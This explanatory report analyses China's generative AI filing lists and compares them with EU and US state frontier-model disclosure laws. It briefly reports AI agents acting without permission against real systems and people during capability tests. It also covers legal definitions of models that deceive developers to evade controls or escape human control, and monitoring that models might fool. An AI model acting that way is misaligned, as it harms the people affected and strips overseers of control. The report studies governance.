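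Faster reviews can also raise the count even if development hasn't sped up. Suppose companies submit 50 services a month and each review takes four months, so 200 are always under review. If officials cut the wait to two months, only 100 will be under review, and the other 100 will join the list once, on top of the usual 50 a month. Beijing says it has halved its average wait, so part of the growth in 2026 may come from faster reviews.

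Qian explains that some filings are for models that companies made by fine-tuning open ones rather than by training from scratch. The leading developers had slowed their own filings by 2025, when they were mainly improving models already on the list.

Registrations have grown faster than filings. There were 35 registrations for every 100 filings at the end of 2024, and 77 by October 2026. New registrations overtook new filings in July and August 2026, by 133 to 124, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). In the next two months, there were 224 new registrations and 133 new filings.

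In 2025, Trivium China predicted that competition would move from basic models to applications, with fewer new filings for basic models and a surge in applications. The prediction about applications looks right, but filings have also kept rising. They nearly tripled between the first and last periods of 2026, though the list's totals don't show how many were for general-purpose models.

The CAC has also begun to count some types of service separately. Its notices since July include ten on-device services for phones, and the notice of 20 November includes one "human-like" service, the category for AI companions and similar products. The market has many more companion apps than that. Some may have filed as ordinary chatbots before the new rules took effect on 15 July, and others may still be under review.

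### Three datasets with different totals

In *China's Cyberspace Administration requires firms to file their AI tools*, Liu tells readers of the magazine Wired that the CAC "inadvertently made a guide to the country's homegrown AI revolution". Accounts like this often treat the records as one registry. But the algorithm registry and the generative AI list are separate, and the best-known datasets combine them differently:

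| Dataset | Date | Entries | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivium China | April 2025 | 3,739 | Deep synthesis entries in the algorithm registry (3,234) and the generative AI list (505) |
| Pi and colleagues | November 2025 | 5,822 | The whole algorithm registry, including recommendation and ranking |
| Qian | November 2025 | More than 6,000 | Deep synthesis entries and the generative AI list |

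Trivium's total of 505 probably includes 159 application registrations in addition to the 346 filings the CAC had counted by 31 March 2025. MLex reported that there were already 105 such registrations at the end of 2024.

The two later datasets are also consistent with each other. Pi and colleagues found that 67.3 per cent of registry entries were for generative AI services and another 20 per cent were for technical support of generative AI, or about 5,080 entries in total. Adding the 611 filings and 306 registrations on the generative AI list at the time gives almost exactly 6,000, the size of Qian's dataset.

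The totals of 3,739 and 6,000 can both count the same product twice, because a chatbot can be on both lists. Trivium expects only a few duplicates, but if every service on the generative AI list also had an algorithm filing, 505 of Trivium's 3,739 entries would be duplicates, more than an eighth.

Comparing Trivium's count for one company with Qian's count for another can lead to large errors. Trivium counts 41 entries for China Mobile, the state telecoms operator, across both lists, while Qian finds that it owns three models on the generative AI list.

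Used carefully, the datasets show how quickly generative AI has come to dominate a registry that began with recommendation feeds. Trivium estimated in April 2025 that the CAC was approving 250 to 300 generative tools a month across the two lists. If Pi and colleagues used the same categories, the registry alone gained about 260 generative tools a month between April and November, and the generative AI list added roughly 60 more.

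They also show that the industry has many small participants. The 5,822 entries belong to 3,787 entities, an average of about 1.5 each, and the five largest filers together have 105, less than 2 per cent of the total. That percentage understates the big groups' share because many of their subsidiaries file under their own names.

### Where the companies are and who owns them

Beijing had 1,060 of the entries in Trivium's database, followed by Guangdong with 735, Shanghai with 616 and Zhejiang with 381. Those four technology hubs account for 75 per cent of the total, and adding Jiangsu, in fifth place, raises the share to nearly 80 per cent. The same five account for more than 80 per cent in Qian's later data.

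Other figures suggest that this concentration is real. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, estimated in August 2026 that five provinces made up more than 80 per cent of China's AI industry by size. However, its top five includes Shandong instead of Jiangsu, and Shandong had only 75 of Trivium's entries, or 2 per cent. The institute also counts the infrastructure underneath AI models, which made up 38 per cent of the industry in 2025 and mostly wouldn't need a filing.

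A province's share of the entries doesn't measure the quality of its AI. Zhejiang has about a tenth of them but is home to both Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Trivium links 834 entries, or 22 per cent, to the state. Its definition covers state-owned enterprises, government laboratories, state media and some university companies, as well as any company in which a state-owned entity or investment fund holds shares alongside private investors. A stricter definition would lower the share. Trivium counts Huawei and ByteDance as private, and treating Huawei as an arm of the state would raise the share.

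Trivium ran its ownership searches in bulk and checked only a sample, so it warns that there may be errors. Its text also contains slips, such as a total of 75 entries for the three big state telecoms companies, whose separate figures (41, 38 and 6) add up to 85. These problems are too small to change the finding that most filers are private, which Qian's data support for every year since 2023.

The state plays a larger part where there is little private technology business. In Inner Mongolia, state-owned or state-funded enterprises made three of the five entries, and in Jilin, state-affiliated bodies made four of the seven. Most of the models from central state enterprises that Trivium looked into came from partnerships with technology companies, though China Mobile was the exception. The state's research laboratories are more ambitious, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates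 had at least 30 entries.

Foreign multinationals had 19 entries, or 0.5 per cent, spread over 13 companies. IKEA filed a shopping assistant, and GE Healthcare filed a tool that answers questions about its equipment manuals. Only Canva had filed a tool for other businesses to build on. Trivium concludes that foreign companies use generative AI in China to support what they already sell there, and don't compete in AI itself.

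The foreign share is probably a little too low, because Trivium may have missed joint ventures and companies that file through a local partner. It also predates the filings for Apple's and Samsung's phones. The share is based on who files, so a Chinese company's product counts as Chinese even if it is adapted from Meta's Llama.

### What the products are for

Trivium used DeepSeek's chatbot to sort the entries by industry, then reviewed 500 of the results and found them fairly accurate. Tools for images, sound and video were the largest category with 1,114 entries, followed by general-purpose AI with 939. Together they make up 55 per cent of the entries. Education had 222, health 203 and finance 132, while agriculture had only 11.

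The education figure reflects a 2021 government policy that largely shut down private tutoring. Trivium's data show education companies returning as AI businesses, some with apps for practising English.

Trivium is surprised by the low figure for agriculture, given the size of the market. This may indeed be an opening for a new company. But the lists cover only services to the public, so a system that plans irrigation for one large farm wouldn't appear on them, even if such systems were common.

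### Who builds on whose model

Each of the 955 application registrations links a product to a filed model, and outsiders can trace that link through the label on the live product, which names the model. Mercedes-Benz's assistant in China, for example, is built on a model from Douyin, part of ByteDance, so a driver can infer that the assistant's language ability comes mostly from ByteDance's engineers.

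A patient analyst could collect these labels from every registered product and rank the models by how many products use them. The ranking would be better evidence of quality than a count of filings, because a company that adds a chatbot to its app can try several models first and will lose customers if it picks a bad one.

Price and existing cloud computing contracts would also affect the ranking. A product with a hundred users would count as much as one with ten million unless the analyst weighted the links by number of users.

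The labels also leave out a lot of borrowing. A company that calls Qwen over the internet has to name it, but one that downloads Qwen, fine-tunes it and files the result as its own model can display its own name. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is even harder to see. After DeepSeek's rise, the electricity company State Grid announced that it would improve its Guangming model this way, but Guangming would still appear under State Grid's name.

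### Paying companies to file

Local governments have turned filing into a competition. The Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) announced in January that the city had more than 200 filed models, 30 per cent of the national total. By the end of February the share was 27 per cent, based on the 216 filings Beijing officials reported that month and the CAC's national total of 796.

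Shenzhen, Shanghai's Xuhui District and other places pay subsidies for filings, and a subsidy can be larger than the computing bill for a serious model and far larger than the cost of adapting someone else's. Xuhui's top reward is worth about US$715,000, while Qian notes that the start-up MiniMax reported spending about US$535,000 to rent the computers that trained its M1 model.

Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for foundation models trained on at least 10 billion tokens. DeepSeek used almost 1,500 times as many to train V3, so the minimum excludes very few models.

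Some subsidies go to customers. A development zone in Beijing gives "model vouchers" to organisations that use AI in fields such as medicine, education and manufacturing. 北京经济技术开发区's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南*, the zone's guide for applicants, says a voucher covers up to half the cost of the model service, to a maximum of 5 million yuan. A hospital that spends 3 million yuan could get 1.5 million back, but only if the model is on file with the CAC.

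The vouchers also cover models that a customer runs privately on its own computers. A developer that sells only such models may have no legal duty to make a generative AI filing, but it has good reason to make one anyway, because without it the developer's product would cost the hospital twice as much as an equally priced competitor. So the list probably includes some models that the public-opinion test alone would have left out.

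Subsidies may affect where companies file as well as how many filings there are. Qian suspects that some entries come from companies moving to wherever the reward is highest. The richest regions offer the most money, but they also have the most engineers and customers, so the lists can't show how much of the clustering the payments cause.

### What the count leaves out

Because the CAC publishes only completed filings, nobody outside the government can calculate a pass rate. The 133 filings in September and October could be nearly all the applications officials decided in those months or a small fraction of them. The missing data also makes provinces hard to compare, since one with few entries might have few developers or a slow office.

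Other counts show how many models may be missing from the list. China had released 1,509 large models by July 2025, according to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025). Fewer than 611 services had completed a filing by then, so at most about 40 per cent of the models could have had their own filing. Some of the gap exists because model families share one entry, and some because research and internal models are exempt.

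The gap is much wider for companies. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports that 55,000 generative AI companies were set up in China in those six months. Companies completed 240 filings and 163 registrations in the same period. Presumably, most of the new companies had nothing to offer the public yet and many never will.

Other companies have a product but don't realise they need to file. In *企业AI备案了吗？* (2026), the lawyers 朱 and 吕 write that businesses are adding AI models to customer service, marketing and training, and often give too little thought to whether they are allowed to launch straight away.

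The 2026 enforcement campaign is the best available evidence on products that stay off the list, but it is hard to interpret. The CAC's statement of 6 July lists failure to file or register first among the campaign's targets. The first phase's total of more than 14,000 AI products is over six times the 2,200 filings and registrations on the list at the end of October. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that a second phase, aimed mainly at false and harmful content, had dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps by early September.

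The 14,000 total includes agents, which can be little more than a character or a set of instructions that a user has added to someone else's chatbot, so not all of it should be counted as missing entries. Agents seem to have dominated a similar campaign in 2025. Its first phase dealt with more than 3,500 AI products nationwide, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative*. Shanghai alone took down about 2,700 agents, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). If the national total includes Shanghai's agents, they make up about three quarters of it.

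The campaign may also have changed the list. Companies completed 49 registrations in March and April 2026, when the campaign began, then 68, 133 and 224 in the next three periods. Over the summer, the app stores of Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo tightened their rules for developers and rechecked apps they already carried. Some of the new registrations are probably for products that had been available for a year or more, so part of the apparent boom in AI applications in late 2026 may come from companies belatedly registering existing apps.

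## What European and American laws disclose about frontier models, and when

In the European Union and three American states, the most demanding rules apply to models trained with very large amounts of computation, which is a different trigger for disclosure from the CAC's. These rules address severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, rather than forbidden content.

The EU's and California's rules were in force by December 2026. New York's take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's phase in between that date and 1 January 2028.

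### The EU's early notice

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Every provider of such a model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The public gets only the summary; the documentation is for the Commission's AI Office and for businesses that build on the model, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains.

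Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models that are very capable or have a large effect on the EU market. The main threshold is more than 10²⁵ operations in training, according to a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a model with 100 billion parameters passes it after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* (2026). Developers reserve computers well before a large training run, as the Act's preamble notes in the passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, so they can usually predict how much computation the run will use. The AI Office may therefore hear of a model before training has finished, or even before it has started.

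The public learns which models have systemic risk after the Commission does. The Commission must publish and update a list of these models while protecting trade secrets, but the Act sets no deadline for adding a model. A provider can also argue in its notification that its model doesn't belong in this category.

According to a European Commission Q&A, most providers of the most advanced models have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. Signatories prepare a report for the AI Office on a model's systemic risks, and what they have done about them, by the time they put the model on the market. The Code asks for a public summary only where this helps to assess or reduce those risks, and companies may leave out sensitive commercial information.

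These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can now demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order corrective measures and fine a provider €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026).

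The AI Office may not have enough staff to use these powers fully. The think tank Pour Demain found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, in a report cited by Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI systems doesn't directly affect these powers.

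### California's public report

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies much more on publication. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. This is ten times the European threshold. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, and a "large" one if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text.

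A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website explaining how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The framework covers models that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or that escape human control. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

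The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, so the requirement mostly turned common practice into law. A rival can use a framework to learn which dangers a developer tests for, but not how any particular model performed.

The developer must publish the results in a second document, the transparency report, by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, supported languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework.

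These summaries can reveal a lot about capability in a few dangerous fields. If a report showed that a model gave biologists little useful help but found serious flaws in widely used software on its own, a competitor would conclude that the model was very good at programming. The report wouldn't have to cover the model's ability in mathematics or translation, its size, or how much computation the developer used.

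The law doesn't specify how detailed the summaries should be. Companies may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses reasonable mistakes made in good faith. The state attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, according to GovBuddy's copy of the law, *SB 53* (2025).

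### What officials hear about internal use

California's law covers models that a developer uses only internally, which the CAC's rules exempt. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff who need to see them.

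The European model report also covers internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Code's requirement to describe how a model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in developing or evaluating other models. But the AI Office gets the report only around the time the model goes on the market. If the developer never sells the model, the AI Office may have only the notification, and possibly not even that, because the Act's definition of a provider involves placing a model on the market.

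Charnock and colleagues object that neither set of rules specifies what developers should report about these models. They propose a list of items:

| Subject | Examples of what a developer would report |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research and software engineering; how the internal model is related to public ones; its share of the computation the company spends on running models |
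| Use | The tasks it does, how long it works without human steering, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
| Safety measures | Monitoring, and attempts to find out whether the model can fool the monitors |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access and what happens after an incident |

Competitors could learn a great deal from the first two rows. If a developer suddenly moved most of its computation to an internal model that could work unsupervised for days, a rival could infer that the developer was automating its research and that a stronger product was probably coming. Charnock and colleagues accept that publishing such figures could reveal a new training run long before release and push competitors to speed up their own work. They therefore propose that developers publish only general summaries and send the sensitive details to regulators or trusted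 outside reviewers.

That arrangement protects the developer's plans, but the public would have to trust that someone reads the reports carefully. Some developers already publish more than the law requires. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model before releasing the model, and that the company said its staff were on average four times as productive with an early version.

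### Incidents that don't count

California also requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The definition covers stolen or altered model weights and loss of control of a model only if someone is hurt or killed. Other harm counts only if it reaches the catastrophic scale. The only other case is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers and caused $10 million in damage, the developer wouldn't have to report it unless the agent had also deceived the developer in this way.

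*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each described agents acting without permission against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten test runs. Schwab and colleagues also cite a comparison that found neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules require companies to report near misses.

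The incident reports are not public. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary without names, so readers may learn that a model deceived its developer but not which model.

### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York and Illinois use California's definitions and impose most of the same duties. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers of advanced models operate across the country.

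New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules on reporting and publication, so New York could later require more detail than California.

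The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* also requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but no technical information. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

That list will give as little detail as the CAC's, but a name on it should be much more informative. A company counts as a large frontier developer only if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or begun to, and has revenue above $500 million. Competitors could therefore learn from a new name that a company is working on a model of this size, perhaps before it has released one. But the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, so a company could stay off the list for a year for $365,000 plus those fees.

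Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed an AI safety law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent annual audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. The engrossed bill, a version from before the signing, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and how good its internal controls are, but doesn't have to measure what the model can do.

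The engrossed bill also requires the summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, which would make it much easier to compare developers than it is with the CAC's Word documents and pictures.

Federal law could override all three states' laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a light-touch national standard. By March 2026, the White House was also urging Congress to pre-empt state laws, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

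### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a large developer plans to sell a new model in China, the EU and California. The developer has revenue far above $500 million, has signed the EU's Code, and already publishes a safety framework. Training the model will take 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds both the EU and California thresholds.

On 4 January 2027 the developer reserves enough computers to do 2 × 10²⁴ operations a day. Training runs for 100 days, from 1 February to 11 May. Staff begin to use the model for coding and research on 17 May. On 1 July, businesses can start buying access, and the developer submits its filing for a public chatbot in China. Officials take two months, Beijing's average, and the chatbot launches everywhere on 1 September.

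| Date in 2027 | Event | What officials learn | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 January | Deadline for notifying the Commission, two weeks after the developer knew the model would pass 10²⁵ operations | The AI Office learns that the model is coming | Nothing, unless the Commission puts the model on its list |
| 5 February | Training passes 10²⁵ operations | Nothing new | Nothing |
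| 22 March | Training passes 10²⁶ operations | Nothing; California doesn't require a notice | Nothing |
| 17 May | Internal use begins | California gets a summary of any risk assessment by about the end of June; Chinese officials get nothing | Nothing |
| 1 July | Launch to businesses | The AI Office gets the model report; a Chinese provincial office gets the filing documents and test accounts | California's transparency report and the EU's summary of training content |
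| 1 September | Public launch | The CAC has finished its content tests and issued a number | Anyone can try the model |
| 20 November | CAC's national notice, if it keeps to its 2026 timetable | Nothing new | The service's name, company and filing number |
| 1 December | Major update | The AI Office probably gets an updated report; Chinese officials learn of it only if the developer reports it | A new transparency report in California; probably no change to the CAC's list |

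The AI Office learns of the model 164 days before Chinese officials receive any documents, but the notification is confidential, so the European public learns nothing from it.

Competitors learn the most when the model launches to businesses. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, not counting outside testers, so the developer has to publish its test summaries on its website when the first business customer gets access. Chinese competitors can read them there two months before the chatbot launches in China and 142 days before the national notice.

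China's older algorithm registry might also list the model as a technical supporter's product after the business launch. The developer would have ten working days, until 15 July, to file. If the authorities then used their full thirty working days, the entry would appear on 26 August. This assumes that officials accept the business version as a service that isn't open to the public. If they didn't, the developer would need the generative AI filing first and couldn't offer the model to Chinese businesses until September.

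The public launch in September leads to little new disclosure in Europe or California, because the model hasn't changed since July. In December, California's law again makes the most information public. But the law doesn't define a "substantially modified" model, and the developer's framework describes how the developer decides whether a model qualifies. A developer that prefers to say little can therefore try to classify an improvement as minor.

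If the developer had kept the model for its own staff, the table would contain no public disclosures. Only the January notification and California's summaries of internal risks would remain, and both are confidential.

### The main differences, side by side

| | China's generative AI filing | EU rules for models with systemic risk | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A service for the mainland public that could influence opinion or mobilise people | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, or a Commission decision based on capability or impact | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million |
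| Recipient | Provincial office and CAC, then the public for a short entry | AI Office and business customers; the public gets summaries | The public at deployment; a state office for internal use and incidents |
| Detail | Scores for forbidden content and refusals, data sources, test accounts | Technical documentation, risk assessments and safety measures | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results |
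| Timing | Before public launch; the public entry often follows the launch | Notice during or before training; model report at market launch | By first deployment; internal use every three months; incidents within 15 days |
| Power to block | Yes, before launch | Yes, through orders to a provider, but no prior approval | None |
| Penalty | Authorities can take an unfiled service offline | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Up to $1 million per violation |

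Penalties also differ greatly among the three systems. A company with €10 billion in turnover could face a European fine of €300 million, while California's maximum for a single violation would be about 0.01 per cent of its turnover. In China the main penalty is being kept out of the market until the service passes review.

The CAC checks whether a service can reach the public and tests its content before launch, while the Western laws focus on how much computation went into a model and what severe harm it could do. None of the Western laws requires a government to test a model before release. The difference between the two approaches is smaller in several cases.

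The EU's AI Office and China's CAC both receive much more than they publish. Competitors can't read the confidential European model reports or the Chinese safety assessments. But European officials learn more about dangerous capabilities, because the model reports focus on them and the Chinese assessments are mostly about other things.

In a Californian report, a developer could treat a detailed test result as a trade secret and publish a vague sentence instead. It would have to describe the redaction, so a rival would know that something was missing. The CAC's entries don't show whether anything has been left out.

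A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has to publish only the seven basic facts, which contain no more evidence of performance than an entry on the CAC's list. Readers can still infer from the report that the company has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Schwab and colleagues discuss the argument that a provider can give European customers full documentation and everyone else much less, because it can change the paperwork without changing the model. Others reply that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so signatories will follow them everywhere. Both could be right, since signatories may apply a safety measure worldwide while the report describing it remains confidential in Brussels.

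### Would the thresholds have caught DeepSeek?

DeepSeek-V3 would not have met either threshold on computation alone, despite its strong results in mathematics and programming. Its training took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one.

The European Commission can decide that a model below the threshold is capable enough to count as a systemic risk, but someone has to notice the model first. A company releasing such a model in Europe today would still have to publish the summary of its training content, because that duty applies to every general-purpose model.

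California has no such fallback, but from 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. They usually can't now, because the developer doesn't have to publish the model's total computation.

None of these laws exempts Chinese developers that sell in the places it covers. But few governments outside the EU are likely to require them to disclose anything. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

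### What developers disclosed in practice

Laws set only a minimum for disclosure. The best measure of what companies publish is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). It scores 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering training data, computation, capabilities, risks and how people use the models.

| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
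|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

DeepSeek and Alibaba, the first Chinese companies in the index, were in the same group as the leading American developers but towards its lower end. Together with Meta they averaged 30, so the other four in the group averaged about 40. All three release open weights, but the index also counts information that testing a model can't reveal, such as where the training data came from.

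The difference between the countries is small compared with the differences between companies. The American company xAI scored 14, less than half the average for DeepSeek's group. Neither Chinese company prepared a report for the index, so Wan and colleagues gathered the information themselves, as they did for Anthropic. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the Chinese developers' scores may be low partly because they put little effort into the index.

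The scores are weak evidence of who has the best models. IBM came first with 95 points, and all three companies in the top group sell mainly to businesses, which often want documentation.

The scores show that companies tend to publish the results of capability and risk tests, which the CAC's lists lack, but often explain their methods poorly. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being especially capable, so competitors should treat a developer's published results with some caution.

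The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. New indicators make the two years hard to compare and may explain part of the fall, but some companies did withdraw information. Companies that signed the EU's Code scored slightly higher, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. The index came out before California's law took effect and before the Commission could enforce its rules, so it can't show how much difference either has made.

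The laws may not reverse the decline in disclosure where companies are most secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations to train its flagship model, but it didn't give a figure in 2025. Neither the EU nor California requires it to publish the number again. A developer that used a thousand times as much computation would exceed both laws' thresholds and still wouldn't have to publish its total.

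## What rivals at home and abroad can do with the information

A Chinese phone maker that wants to know whether Apple will launch its AI before the new year can get a little help from the CAC's lists. An American official deciding on chip exports would learn hardly anything from them about how close Chinese models are to American ones. The Chinese state learns far more than either, because it also gets the documents behind the entries.

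| Reader | What the filings help with | What they leave open | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese competitor | Which companies may launch, and roughly what kind of product | The launch date, the product's quality and spending on safety | Company announcements, suppliers and the product itself |
| Foreign company | Which Chinese models a local partner can lawfully offer | How Chinese rivals will compete in other countries | Open weights, prices and app rankings abroad |
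| Foreign government | How many companies take part, where they are and who owns them | How far ahead or behind the best Chinese models are | Its own tests of the models, and technical papers |
| Chinese state | Each public service's data sources, safety measures and behaviour before launch | Models that companies use only internally | Inspections and direct questions to the company |

### Competitors in China

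MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) reports that the CAC cleared seven phone services in July 2026, which took Apple, Samsung and the Chinese phone makers on the list past a key regulatory hurdle at the same time. The Chinese companies already knew that Apple wanted to bring its AI to China, and they now learned that it had permission. They could bring forward their own features or advertise more before Apple's AI arrived.

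The notice also prompted other companies to comment. Daring Fireball's *Apple Intelligence OK'd to Launch in China* (2026) quotes a same-day South China Morning Post report in which representatives of Alibaba and Baidu confirmed that they were working with Apple. So the unnamed source in the Reuters report was right about Baidu, at least in July, even though the phone's licence records list only Apple's and Alibaba's services. A developer that had hoped to supply Apple learned more from these two statements than from the entry.

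The entry was a poor guide to when the service would launch. Deep News' *Apple's AI Service for China Receives Official Green Light After Two-Year Wait* said only that the launch was "one step closer". Three months later, Tate's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (2026) noted that Apple still hadn't released the service in mainland China. Competitors got a better clue the next day, when Tim Cook, Apple's executive chairman, said in an interview in Shanghai that a test version would come out that month, according to China Daily. It reached developers only a few days late.

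A competitor needs the product itself to judge its quality. After Apple accidentally switched the features on in March, City News Service reported that the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman thought the release was a mistake, partly because the features seemed to rely on Google's reverse image search and China blocks Google's services. A competitor could infer that Apple hadn't finished adapting the software for China, which nobody could have learned from the July entry.

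Spending on safety is hard to observe anywhere. A Chinese developer that has filed knows roughly what it costs to write the question banks and compile the blocked keywords, so it knows the minimum effort behind a rival's entry, but it can't tell whether the rival employs five testers or five hundred. Outside tests would be better evidence. For example, Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

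### Foreign companies and governments

A foreign company that sells in China can use the lists to choose a supplier. For example, a car maker that wants a voice assistant can check whether a supplier's model is on file. A product that calls a filed model needs only the lighter registration, so choosing one could spare the car maker from preparing a full safety assessment.

A foreign AI developer that competes with Chinese companies outside China learns much less from the lists. A Chinese company doesn't need an entry for a service it offers only abroad, and an entry for its domestic service includes no prices or test results. The foreign developer would learn more by downloading any open models the company has released and comparing them with its own.

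Governments can do the same and also test the models for dangerous capabilities. The lists may still help them study Chinese policy, since the entries show which regions and state-owned companies are active.

China gets more information from American disclosure rules than the United States gets from China's, because California makes large developers publish test summaries and the CAC's lists contain none. The difference matters less when a Chinese developer has published its model's weights and a technical report, as DeepSeek did.

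### What the Chinese state learns from foreign firms

Officials can ask a provider for more than the filing documents. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, officials inspecting a provider can require it to explain the sources, size and type of its training data, its annotation rules and how its algorithm works. The provider must also give them the technical and data support they need.

Foreign companies face the same demands, so Apple and Samsung will have had to describe their training data and content moderation, and probably to provide test accounts without the moderation layer. With those accounts, officials could have judged each model's unfiltered answers before Chinese buyers could try the product.

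A foreign company that files its own model has to explain that model to Chinese officials. If it instead builds a product on a Chinese partner's filed model, most of the technical documents will concern the partner's work. Apple seems to be doing some of both, but its documents are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much officials learned about Apple's own methods. A company that offers no AI to the public in mainland China reveals nothing through this process.

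Article 19 gives this material some protection by requiring organisations and staff who take part in safety assessments and inspections to keep trade secrets, state secrets and personal information confidential. It also forbids them to leak the information or pass it on unlawfully. The duty appears to cover outside agencies too, which matters because some of the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed said the CAC had outsourced its tests.

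Fewer government bodies may see the documents than companies once feared. Bit Wise reports that an April 2023 draft of the Measures referred to an older type of assessment that also involved the police, and concludes that the CAC is now the only agency enforcing the generative AI filing. But provincial offices also handle the documents, so several groups of officials and contractors may read a single application.

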